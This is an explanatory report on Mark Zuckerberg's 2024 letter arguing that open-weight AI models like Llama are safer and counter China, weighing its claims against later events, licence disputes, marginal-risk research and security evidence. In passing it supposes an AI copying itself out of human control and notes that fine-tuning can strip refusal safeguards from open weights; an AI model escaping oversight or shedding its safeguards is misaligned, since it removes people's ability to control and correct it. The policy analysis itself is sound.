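# Meta's 2024 claims that open-weight AI is safer and counters China, and how they held up

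## Open-weight models, Llama and the events since July 2024

"Open Source AI is the Path Forward" is an open letter that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published on 23 July 2024. On the same day, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, a family of large language models, so that people could download the models and run them on their own machines. Zuckerberg argued that models released this way are safer than the ones companies keep on their own servers. He also argued that withholding the weights of American models would not stop China and would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage.

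### What weights are

A language model predicts how a text continues. It breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The weights are the numbers that each layer uses in this arithmetic. Before training, they are random and the model's output is gibberish. The developer then runs a very large amount of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next token more likely. When training ends, the developer saves the weights as files. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, describes weights as learned parameters that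 overlay a model's architecture to produce an output from a given input. Because weights are parameters, developers give a model's size as a number of parameters.

The code around the weights is small by comparison. In the comments under LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), a short notice of the letter on a news site for Linux developers, one reader put the code needed to run a language model at about 1,000 lines of C. Another likened the weights to a compiled program and the training data to its source code. The comparison is partly apt, because someone can run a compiled program or a set of weights without being able to tell how it was made. But weights are much easier to modify than compiled code, because anyone with suitable hardware can continue training them.

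Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta published in August 2026, has about 30 billion parameters. Mynavi News (2026), in *Meta、PCで動く300億パラメータAI「Muse Glimmer」公開 AIモデルのオープン化を再加速*, reported that it needs more than 55 gigabytes of memory at full precision. Meta reduced the language model's weights to less than 20 gigabytes by storing each one in roughly four bits, so the model fits on a well-equipped home computer and works without an internet connection. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and few people own a machine that can hold it. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* reported on the day Llama 3.1 was released that most developers would want a hosted copy, and that Meta had arranged for 25 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to offer one.

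### Open and closed models, and why publication is final

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's, and outsiders send requests and get answers, usually for a fee. Meta sells its closed model Muse Wonder this way, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*. Because the developer or its partner controls the machines that handle each request, they can log and screen requests, cut off a customer, change the model overnight or withdraw it.

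Users can download an open-weight model's files, run them on hardware of their choice and alter them as they like. The developer does not see what they do with the model unless they report it.

The developer also cannot take the files back. It can close its download page, and hosting sites can delete their copies, but neither step removes files people have already downloaded, and anyone who has them can make identical copies. The weights run without a connection to the developer, so the developer cannot switch them off. Platformer noted on the day of the letter that Meta lost control of Llama 3.1 the moment it went online, while its rivals kept broad power to shut their systems down. Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2024) allows the company to end the rights of a user who breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the files. But Meta would first have to learn of the breach,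 and a user who ignores the demand still has a working model.

A developer that finds a fault in a published model can release a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch. A company can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, but it cannot reverse that decision once people have downloaded them.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and safeguards

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, usually far less than was used to train it originally. A hospital, for instance, might download a model and train it on several thousand of its own discharge letters, so that it drafts new ones in the format the doctors expect. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, because the model can already handle language and only has to learn the format. The result is a derivative, a new model made by modifying a published one.

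Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one called the teacher. For example, Mynavi News reported that Meta first trained Muse Glimmer on outputs of the larger Muse Spark, then on long documents and data about agent tasks (jobs in which a model plans steps and uses software tools). In the last stage, Meta combined several methods, including a form of distillation in which the smaller model writes its own answers and Meta uses the teacher's predictions to correct them. The simplest form of distillation requires only the teacher's answers, so a closed model can also serve as a teacher, whether or not its developer agrees.

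Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. If a developer trains a model on many examples of refusing questions such as how to make a nerve agent, the model will probably decline to answer them. A separate program may also scan the question and the answer and block either. For example, according to Stan (2026), *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, the Chinese technology company Alibaba said it had added safety training to its new flagship model to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and had removed training data aimed at improving cyberattack skills.

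An open-weight model's tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in its weights, so it is included in the download, but fine-tuning can weaken it, just as fine-tuning can teach a model to write discharge letters. A filter is separate software that people who run the model themselves can leave out.

### Llama up to July 2024

Meta announced the first model, then spelled LLaMA, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, for non-commercial work. Within about two weeks, somebody had posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a link for sharing files directly between users' computers, and copies spread well beyond the people Meta had approved. Meta released the Llama 2 weights to the public on 18 July 2023 and permitted commercial use, though with conditions that Fortune (2023) called little-noticed. Llama 3 came out in April 2024, and Llama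 3.1 on 23 July, together with the letter. Meta said that the 405-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest closed models of the time, on some benchmarks. Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, told Platformer that it was "just in range" of the best on others.

### The licence and the words "open source"

Zuckerberg called these models open source, a term Meta has used for them since Llama 2. LWN shared his letter with its readers but remarked that Llama's status as open source was "debatable at best", though it was more open than many alternatives.

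Much of the quarrel comes from the licence. The Llama 3.1 agreement grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the models, and as between Meta and the people who make derivatives, the makers own what they have made. The conditions are these:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse at its sole discretion.
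- All users must follow an acceptable use policy. Among much else it rules out military work, espionage, the operation of critical infrastructure, the writing of malware and the unlicensed practice of law or medicine.
- Anyone who distributes Llama, or a product that contains it, must display the words "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to train another model and then distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama".
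- Anyone who sues Meta on the ground that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses the licence.

The terms of Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred users from using the models or their outputs to improve any other large language model. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) compares the old and new texts and shows that Meta removed this ban in Llama 3.1. From July 2024, developers could therefore distil Llama 3.1 into their own models, provided they followed the naming rule and the other terms.

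The Open Source Initiative had objected since Llama 2 to Meta describing its models as open source. The organisation's definition of open-source software bars a licence from discriminating against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it welcomed the wider access Meta was giving, but held that the limit on large companies and the use policy each break the definition. It argued against restricting uses because nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel, for example, ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets because its licence allowed those uses. The organisation did not dispute that Meta might want to hold back competitors, only that a licence which does so is open source.

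Meta and the Open Source Initiative also disagree about what a developer must publish for a model to count as open source. In October 2024, three months after Meta's letter, the organisation issued version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. It requires a developer to release not only the weights but also the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data that the developer cannot share may stay private, but the developer must describe them in full. InfoQ (2024) summarised the requirements as data information, code and parameters. Meta publishes Llama's weights but not its training data, as the technology news site The Decoder pointed out when the definition appeared. Meta replied that no single definition of open-source AI exists and that older definitions do not fit current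 models.

The Open Source Initiative argued in a later statement, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, that the new definition was not needed to judge Llama 3 because the licence already failed the old one. It also complained that newer versions shut out people in the European Union. The Llama 3.1 licence contains no such clause, but a contributor to the Initiative's forum found one in the Llama 4 terms that applies to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

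The term "open-weight" avoids the dispute because it covers any model whose weights people can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the data and code are public. One of the two objections can also apply without the other. Meta published Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limit on large companies and no list of banned uses. Yet Griffin and Wagner observed in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that users do not get everything that went into the model.

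### Events since the letter

- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers.
- April 2025: Meta released Llama 4, and in Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* the threshold of 700 million users remained.
- July 2025: Zuckerberg published a letter on "superintelligence", AI that surpasses human abilities, in which he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", a passage that Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, put in the headline.
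- September 2025: Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, passed Llama in downloads.
- April 2026: Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) called a departure from Llama.
- 10 August 2026: Zuckerberg published a new essay, "The Future is for Everyone", in which he again made the case for open source, and Meta released Muse Glimmer on the same day, as Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reported.
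- 12 October 2026: Meta launched the closed models Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, a family that, according to Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, the company says can compete at the frontier, the level of the most capable models in existence.
- 15 October 2026: Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which its AI chief Alexandr Wang called the most capable American open-weight model to date.
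- 16 November 2026: Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights and said that smaller versions would soon be available, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

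## The argument of the 2024 letter, step by step

In his letter, Zuckerberg argues that open release is good for developers, for Meta and for the world. His claims about safety and China are part of the third argument. The letter begins with Linux, the operating system that developed alongside closed rivals and now runs most servers and, as part of Android, most phones. He predicts that AI models will develop in the same way.

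Legislators were part of his audience. Time reported that week that California's SB 1047 and the federal ENFORCE Act would have limited which systems companies like Meta could release openly. It called the letter "a deft political move" and noted that many of the investors and executives who praised it had been campaigning against such limits.

Zuckerberg writes that open-source AI "will be safer than the alternatives", a line the newsletter Transformer quoted in its summary. This claim is a comparison. Judging it therefore requires evidence about harm from closed models as well as from open models such as Llama 3.1.

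### Accidental harm and outside scrutiny

Zuckerberg divides harm into unintentional and intentional. Unintentional harm is harm that a system causes without its operators intending it, such as by giving bad health advice or, in more speculative scenarios, copying itself out of human control. Intentional harm occurs when somebody uses a model to hurt others. He classes most of people's worries about AI, including most catastrophic scenarios, as concerning unintentional harm.

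On unintentional harm, Zuckerberg argues that open models should become safer than closed ones because anyone can examine them, and more examination turns up more faults. He cites open-source software, which he says has been more secure for the same reason.

The argument assumes that somebody who finds a fault can get it fixed, which is easier with a closed model. Maginative's *The Illusion of Open Source AI*, a rebuttal of the letter, gives the example of Google, which pulled Gemini's image generator when it went wrong. Outsiders may find a fault sooner in an open-weight model and even write the fix themselves, but nobody has to install it.

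Outsiders also cannot examine everything about Llama. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists what researchers can do with published weights: study a model's internal workings, run it without safety filters that would interfere with some experiments, and repeat each other's results after a closed developer would have retired the model. But tracing the source of a model's bias also requires the training data, which Meta does not publish for Llama.

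A developer could also give the weights to a few chosen auditors without publishing them. Publication adds scrutiny by people the developer would not have chosen. This may matter a good deal. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that outside critics of earlier digital technologies, including members of the groups that suffered most from them, found problems the developers had missed.

Scrutiny after release works best on faults that are frequent and individually minor. If a model gives bad health advice to thousands of people, some of them will notice and report it. A model that escapes its operators' control might do so only once, and a report would come too late. Zuckerberg applies the same argument to both kinds of fault without explaining why it should work for rare, severe ones.

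### The search-engine baseline and marginal risk

Zuckerberg writes that the starting point for assessing intentional harm should be whether a model can facilitate more harm than information people could quickly find through Google or another search engine. His reason is that developers train models on information already on the internet.

This is a simple form of marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people can already do. Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 authors that included one from Meta and one from the Open Source Initiative, had published a fuller version five months before the letter. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security, and it has six steps:

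1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources and by what method.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition, including with the help of open models.
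6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper assessed seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects ranging from fraudulent emails to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. It concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to demonstrate added risk, but not that they were wrong. Their incompleteness also doesn't show that there is no added risk.

They then worked through two threats themselves. The first was the use of AI to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker can exploit. They judged the marginal risk low at that time because they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, attackers had long had automated tools for finding vulnerabilities, and defenders could use the same tools. The second was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, for which they judged the marginal risk considerable.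 Once somebody has fine-tuned an open image model to depict a particular person, people without any expertise can use it. Many such models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading.

Zuckerberg's test is narrower than this framework because it mainly concerns information and uses a search engine as its only baseline. A search engine cannot produce a fake picture of a named person. It also cannot answer follow-up questions or work out which step of a procedure went wrong, and that help may matter more to an unskilled person than the information itself. However, Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, in which case a better source of it would add little. They also warned against assuming that closed models are inherently safer, because users can get around their safeguards too. This supports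 Zuckerberg, since a fair comparison has to take those weaknesses into account.

Zuckerberg accepts that the baseline may stop being enough. He writes that individuals may at some point be able to use AI to create entirely new harms from information that is already public. Platformer similarly wrote that his arguments seemed sound for models that did little more than repeat their training data, but might not be sound for models that can reason and carry out complex plans.

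The baseline also shifts with each release. Once a company has published a model, critics of the next one have to show that it adds something to what the earlier model already made possible. Ten releases that each raise expected harm by 7% would almost double it, though each might look acceptable by itself. Anyone who applies the test release by release therefore also needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed before the first release.

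Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not determine whether a developer should release a model, because it has no way to weigh the benefits against the risks. It also covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. This limit is more serious for open-weight models, because the developer cannot withdraw the files if an unforeseen risk appears.

Zvi Mowshowitz based his main objection on this in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, a review on his blog. He did not object to the release of Llama 3.1 itself, which he thought was more than 99% likely to be safe enough. But his confidence came from what people already knew about models of that level, and he doubted that Meta's tests would have caught a danger if there had been one. Meta reported that the model gave insignificant help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz argued that this meant little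 unless the testers had used a version with the safeguards removed, since a determined attacker would have one.

He also objected that Zuckerberg had not said at what level of capability Meta would stop publishing. A year later Zuckerberg did say Meta would have to be careful about what it released, as Nolan reported.

### More compute against less

Zuckerberg argues that a balance of power will limit the misuse of more capable models. If everyone has access to similar generations of models, he writes, governments and institutions with more compute (processing power for running AI) "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". He compares this to Meta's social networks, where the company's larger AI systems catch bad actors who use smaller ones.

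A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that an organisation's software has 1,000 components, and that each has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Suppose also that the flaws are independent of each other and that the attacker can use an AI model to examine every component. With n components and a chance p of a flaw in each, the chance of at least one opening is

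1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Each component is very likely to be sound, but the attacker needs only one flawed component.

Now suppose the defenders have the same model and more machines. They search the code before the attacker does and fix most of what they find, which cuts the chance of a flaw in each component tenfold, to 0.01%. The chance that the attacker finds an opening falls to 9.5%, even though the attacker's model is as capable as before, because fewer flaws remain.

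Andrea Miotti, executive director of the campaign group Control AI, told Time that with catastrophic dangers "offense needs only to get lucky once", while defence has to succeed every time. The 63% figure illustrates his point, and the 9.5% figure is the best counterargument for software. Defenders can improve their odds further by adding layers of defence. An attacker who had to get through three independent layers, with a 9.5% chance at each, would have a less than 0.1% chance of success. Real layers are seldom fully independent, since one stolen password may open several of them.

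But the improvement has to reach many organisations. An attacker who does not care which organisation they hit could try ten that have each made the tenfold improvement. Together, these have 10,000 components, each with a 0.01% chance of a flaw, so the chance of finding at least one opening is again 63%.

Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, objected in Time magazine that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and few resources. Many hospitals and local governments in such countries do not have more compute than their attackers, so Zuckerberg's argument applies to them only if someone richer protects them.

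Chaudhry also said that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", and expected the most authoritarian states to use models like Llama to keep themselves in power. Zuckerberg discusses hostile states in the passage on China, but his concern there is whether the United States stays ahead of them. He does not say what would protect people from their own government when that government has the most compute.

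#### Why software is the favourable case

The calculation relies on several features of software. Defenders own the code, so they can search it for flaws before an attacker does. Once they have a patch (a correction to the code), they can copy it to a million machines at almost no cost, and installing it removes the flaw. Kapoor and colleagues added that defenders have better access to their own systems and can monitor them for attacks at machine speed. They said their conclusion of low risk depends on defenders keeping the better tools and investing in their use.

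Biology has few of these features. Defenders cannot update people's immune systems remotely. More compute might help them design a vaccine faster, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to people one at a time. Meanwhile, the disease would keep spreading without any further effort from the attacker. If cases doubled every three days, one case would become about a million in 60 days. Miotti also made this comparison, saying that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to deploy. A large advantage in compute therefore helps defenders much less here. The best defences are those in place before an attack, such as stocks of protective equipment, and those that stop the attacker from obtaining materials.

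Fake sexual imagery is an even harder case, although it is entirely digital. Users make the pictures on private machines, where defenders cannot see them. Platforms can use their own AI to find and remove copies, but they cannot do much about encrypted messages, and by the time they find a copy, someone has already made and shared the picture. The comparison with Meta's social networks favours Zuckerberg's argument because Meta owns the networks where the misuse happens and can delete the accounts responsible.

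#### Whether the defence needs published weights

Without open weights, large institutions such as governments and banks could still get strong AI by buying access to closed models, whose developers try to filter out criminals. Publishing the weights gives criminals the same model without the filter. Open release is therefore safer only if it helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's reference to "governments and institutions with more compute" does not establish this, because those defenders need published weights least.

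The argument is stronger when it focuses on small defenders. The volunteers who maintain a widely used piece of software may not be able to afford a closed service, and a hospital may not be allowed to send its records to one. A closed developer also has trouble telling attackers from defenders. As Kapoor and colleagues noted, someone searching for vulnerabilities may be an attacker or an engineer checking their own product, and the request may look the same. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker may also stop the engineer. How much open release helps on balance depends on how many small defenders would use an open model and how good the closed alternatives are.

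### Theft and the case against closing

Zuckerberg's argument on China starts from the proposal to close American models so that China cannot get them. He writes that this "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies", for the following reasons:

- America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model is small enough to carry away on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from having the security that would make theft difficult.
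- A world with only closed models would probably leave the leading ones in the hands of a few big companies and America's adversaries, while startups, universities and small businesses miss out.
- The strength of the United States is open and decentralised innovation, so restricting American companies to closed development makes it more likely that the country does not lead at all.

He instead recommends an open ecosystem in which leading companies work closely with the American government and its allies, so that those governments benefit first from new advances.

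The remark about the thumb drive is roughly right. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary one-terabyte portable drive. A thief could halve that by storing each parameter in one byte. The software company Neural Magic (2024) published such a version and reported that it kept 98.7% of the original's performance on a set of benchmarks. Running a stolen model takes much more equipment than carrying it. According to Notebookcheck, the full model needs 810 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors, which a state could obtain.

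Miotti responded in Time that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". A company whose models are easy to steal would normally improve its security. The files are large enough that limiting transfer speeds would help. At one gigabit per second, 810 gigabytes would leave a company's network in under two hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, the transfer would take more than nine days, giving somebody a chance to notice. An employee with a portable drive could still get around this limit, so the company would also have to control physical access to the machines.

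Keeping a model closed can be worthwhile even if it does not fully prevent theft. Suppose that China would, on average, steal a closed model six months after an American company finished it. Closing the model would then delay China by six months, which is a long time in this field, and publishing it would remove that delay. Closing would achieve nothing only if theft were nearly certain and nearly immediate, however much companies spent on preventing it. The letter says that security is poor at most companies, but it does not show that security has to be poor.

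The best reply on Zuckerberg's behalf is that if China will get the weights either way, open release lets everyone else have them too. If the models stay closed and theft is certain, only a few American companies and China have the weights. Open release then gives China nothing extra, while others, including American universities and allied governments, gain a lot. This reply is sound if theft is certain, but "everyone" includes criminals and small hostile states that could not have stolen the model themselves. The argument about China therefore depends on the earlier claim that large institutions can keep small bad actors in check.

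The reply also depends on what "access" means. If leading models were closed, startups and universities could still pay to use them. They could not run a model privately, modify it freely or keep using it after the developer withdrew it. That is a real loss, but a smaller one than having no access at all. Zuckerberg's deeper worry is the power a few companies would have over everyone else, and he repeated it in an August 2026 essay, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

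#### Altman's alternative

Two days after the letter, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, raised many of the same worries in a Washington Post article but recommended the opposite approach to security. He wrote that the world could have AI led by the United States and its allies or AI led by authoritarian governments, and that "there is no third option". According to the summary in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024), he called for an American-led coalition and for strong security, far more data centres and power plants, a clear policy on export controls and foreign investment, and new international norms for developing AI.

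The article treats theft as a problem that companies and governments can solve. Axios (2024) quoted Altman's call for better cyberdefence and data-centre security to stop hackers from stealing "key intellectual property such as model weights and AI training data". He also wanted rules on which chips, training data and code American companies could place in data centres abroad. Neither he nor Zuckerberg offered evidence of how much security would stop a determined state.

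Altman wrote, in a sentence that Business Insider highlighted, that making open-source models readily available to developers in the coalition's countries would strengthen America's advantage. He did not explain what would stop developers in other countries from getting those models too. The proposal makes sense if the open models are weaker than the ones the coalition guards. Pablo Chavez, a former Google Cloud policy executive who compared the two articles for the newsletter ChinaTalk, similarly read it as treating open models as a supplementary form of soft power in a coalition built around closed ones.

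Chavez also noticed that neither man discussed China's own AI developers, who already had a fairly strong open-source community. This is a serious omission by both. Altman wants to keep American technology away from China, which achieves less if Chinese companies can build comparable models themselves. Zuckerberg's argument from theft would also matter much less in that case, because it assumes that China needs American models. His conclusion might still hold for a different reason. If China publishes good models anyway, closing American ones mostly affects whose models the rest of the world uses. A November 2024 article in Just Security made this case for openness, asking whether the world should rely on American AI or on increasingly capable open models from China.

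### The lead that open release should preserve

Zuckerberg says that an open ecosystem with close ties to the government can achieve "a sustainable first-mover advantage over the long term". This is hard to reconcile with his explanation, elsewhere in the letter, of why Meta can publish Llama. There he says that releasing a given model "isn't giving away a massive advantage", because the next best models are not far behind.

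The remark about giving little away is mainly about Meta and rival developers, whereas the first-mover advantage is about the United States and China. This distinction does not remove the difficulty. If American companies are level with each other and well ahead of China, publishing Llama does little to weaken Meta against OpenAI, but it gives Chinese developers a model better than any of their own. If China is level too, publication gives it little, but the United States has no lead to sustain. The technology writer M.G. Siegler accepted Zuckerberg's remark as a good reason for open release during the current race, but expected the race to slow eventually.

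The most promising way to reconcile the statements is to suppose that the advantage comes from something other than the weights. The United States might lead because it has more chips, more experienced engineers or faster ways of putting new models to use. It might also lead because developers everywhere build on American models, so that tools and hardware follow American designs. The habits and software of thousands of companies are harder to copy than a file. A reader commenting on Chavez's article made a related point about theft, saying that stolen weights let a rival skip the expensive training but do not provide a computing cluster, the software around the model or the knowledge needed for the next advance.

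Chavez interpreted Zuckerberg as assuming that Chinese spies are already inside, so the aim is to stay ahead of them. But American companies and agencies can benefit first only if someone gives them something before everyone else gets it, such as early access to a model or help using it. Chavez remarked that these details suggest a more closed ecosystem than the letter's main message does, and that Zuckerberg commits only to releasing models openly, without saying how open any particular model should be.

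It is also somewhat doubtful that openness helps a country to lead. Published models let more people experiment, and companies can run them locally and adapt them to data they could not send elsewhere. But Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that developers of open models generally do not see how people use them, while a closed developer can use its users' conversations and feedback to improve its next model. Open models may also spread into many modified versions, so that their developers benefit less from scale. When contributors publish their improvements to Llama, Chinese developers can use them too. Mowshowitz expected people to use the largest Llama 3.1 model mainly to train other models, which would help whoever was behind, and he rejected the idea that this was good for America's position against China.

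### Meta's commercial reasons

Zuckerberg is open about many of Meta's interests. He writes that Apple's control of the iPhone has limited what Meta can build and forced it to pay a share of its revenue. He does not want Meta to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He argues that for Llama to be a real alternative, it needs tools, efficiency improvements and chips designed to run it well, and that outsiders will only create these if they use Llama too. He cites the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published its server and data-centre designs, and says such releases saved the company billions of dollars.

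His other main reason is that Meta does not make its money by selling access to AI models, so giving one away does not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He suggests this explains why closed developers lobby against open source.

Commentators added motives that Zuckerberg left out. Platformer observed that Meta could hold back competitors such as OpenAI by giving away what they sell. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), doubters thought that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field with a free model. Chavez argued that OpenAI has to protect its models because it makes its money by selling them, while Meta mainly uses AI in its own products and does not want powerful suppliers.

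Meta's interest in openness does not make its claims about safety or China false, and Altman was an interested party as well. But Meta's own reasons for publishing its models apply while it earns its money elsewhere and its best model is no better than its rivals' models. If either changed, Meta would lose more by publishing, although the public arguments for openness would be as good or bad as before.

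### What each claim predicts

Each part of the argument leads to expectations that later events could confirm or contradict:

- If scrutiny makes open models safer, outsiders should find serious faults that the developers missed, and the corrections should reach most of the people who run the models. It would count against the claim if faults became public while most users kept the faulty version.
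- If a search engine is the right baseline and models add little to it, people who have an open model should do no better at a harmful task than people who have only the internet. A gap that grows with each generation of models would mean that the claim was true only for a time.
- If more compute keeps attackers in check, well-equipped defenders should find and fix flaws faster than attackers with open models can exploit them. The claim would be in trouble if poorer organisations suffered much more than before, or if the harm came in areas where nobody can issue a patch.
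- If closing models does not work because China steals them, the weights of leading closed models should turn up in Chinese hands. Chinese developers who relied instead on published American weights would be evidence for Miotti's objection. If they needed neither, both Zuckerberg and Altman would have overestimated how much China depends on American models.
- If a closed world shuts out small organisations, startups and universities should be using open weights for work that they could not do through a paid service.
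- If openness helps the United States to lead, American open models should stay ahead of Chinese ones and developers abroad should build on them. Should Chinese open models win those developers, there are two possible explanations, that openness gives no lasting national advantage or that American companies were not open enough, and usage figures alone cannot decide between them.
- If an open ecosystem produces a lasting first-mover advantage, the time that Chinese developers need to match a new American model should not shrink as American releases continue.
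- If Meta publishes because it does not sell access to models, it should become less willing to publish its best model once it starts to sell access.

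## What outside scrutiny finds, and whether it makes open models safer

Outside scrutiny makes a model safer only if outsiders examine it and find its flaws, and someone then repairs those flaws in the copies people run. Zuckerberg's letter is mostly about the first two steps. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that also covered repair. They wrote that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated", as quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

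Open models can lose any advantage in finding flaws if few people install the corrections. As an invented example, suppose the developer of a closed model finds and corrects half of its flaws within a year, and every user gets the corrections because the developer controls the servers. Suppose also that outside scrutiny helps people find and correct 90% of an open model's flaws, but each correction reaches only a share u of the running copies. Open release then repairs 0.9 × u of the flaws in an average copy, which is more than the closed model's 0.5 only if u is above about 56%.

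### The record of open-source software

Long before Zuckerberg compared open models with open-source software, *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) tested whether such software is more secure. It compared 17 widely used programs, eight open and nine closed, that do similar jobs, such as the browsers Firefox and Internet Explorer. Schryen took their published security flaws from the American government's National Vulnerability Database and checked by hand whether the developers had issued a patch for each one.

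The open programs did somewhat better on most measures. The median severity of their flaws was 5.7 on a scale of 0 to 10, against 6.8 for the closed programs, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine). The median share of flaws without a patch was 17.6% for open programs and 30.4% for closed ones. This share varied far more among the closed programs. Microsoft had left 4% of the flaws in Office 2003 unpatched and 66% of those in Internet Explorer 7, while the open programs ranged from 5% to 26%. Schryen concluded that a developer's policy on patching matters more than whether its code is public, though open development seemed to prevent extremely bad patching.

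Seventeen programs are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for open software, and the data end in early 2009. They also cover only published flaws, so they cannot show how many remained undiscovered in either group. Schryen cites an earlier study of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, in which the flaws present from the start had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. People can leave public code unread for a long time. The comparison modestly supports the view that open software is at least as secure as closed software, but gives little support to the stronger view that openness makes it secure.

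A patch also has to reach users. Android phones run a modified version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long Linux fixes took to reach Android. The median was 21.5 days for the shared Android kernel that phone makers build on and 181 days for Google's Pixel phones, though the Pixel figure comes from only eight cases. The delay can be longer when volunteers maintain their own copy of a project, known as a fork. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) found that many easily fixed flaws remain in forks because they have too few maintainers. Meanwhile, the published fix shows attackers where to look, and *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that an open-weight model can help them exploit the flaw before users get the update.

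### Why weights are harder to inspect than code

A programmer who reads source code can find the line that fails to check a password. The fix may change only that line, and other programmers can confirm it by reading it. A model's response to a question about a drug overdose isn't set by any one line in its weights, but by billions of numbers acting together. Testers mostly learn what a model does by running it, and a model that answers 1,000 test questions safely may still fail on the next one.

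Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told Wired that open source works well for operating systems but that people cannot scrutinise AI models in the same way, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. He is right that people cannot read a model's weights as they read source code, but he is perhaps too pessimistic about scrutiny in general, given the experiments with published weights that Kapoor and colleagues listed.

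Correcting weights is also less precise than correcting code. A developer usually trains the model further, which changes many weights at once and may affect behaviour unrelated to the flaw. The corrected model therefore needs new tests.

Outsiders cannot settle some questions with the weights alone. In a discussion of Alibaba's Qwen 3, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that as long as the training data are secret, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model adds back doors (hidden weaknesses an attacker could use later) to the code it writes. This also applies to Llama, whose training data are secret too.

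### Which models researchers use

Publishing a model's weights lets researchers examine it, but doesn't ensure that they will. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), published in August 2026, measured which language models appear in scientific work, using 21.3 million papers from the S2ORC corpus. A program first searched the full text for model names and found about 340,000 papers that contained one. Text classifiers then removed names that meant something else (Gemini is also a constellation), models that a paper mentioned but didn't use, and notes that ChatGPT had helped with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

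Dunivin separated papers that use one family of models, where the choice says most about what researchers prefer, from papers that use several, which often compare models with each other. These are the shares for the first half of 2026:

| Model family | Share of papers that use one family | Share of papers that use several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI, closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
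| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
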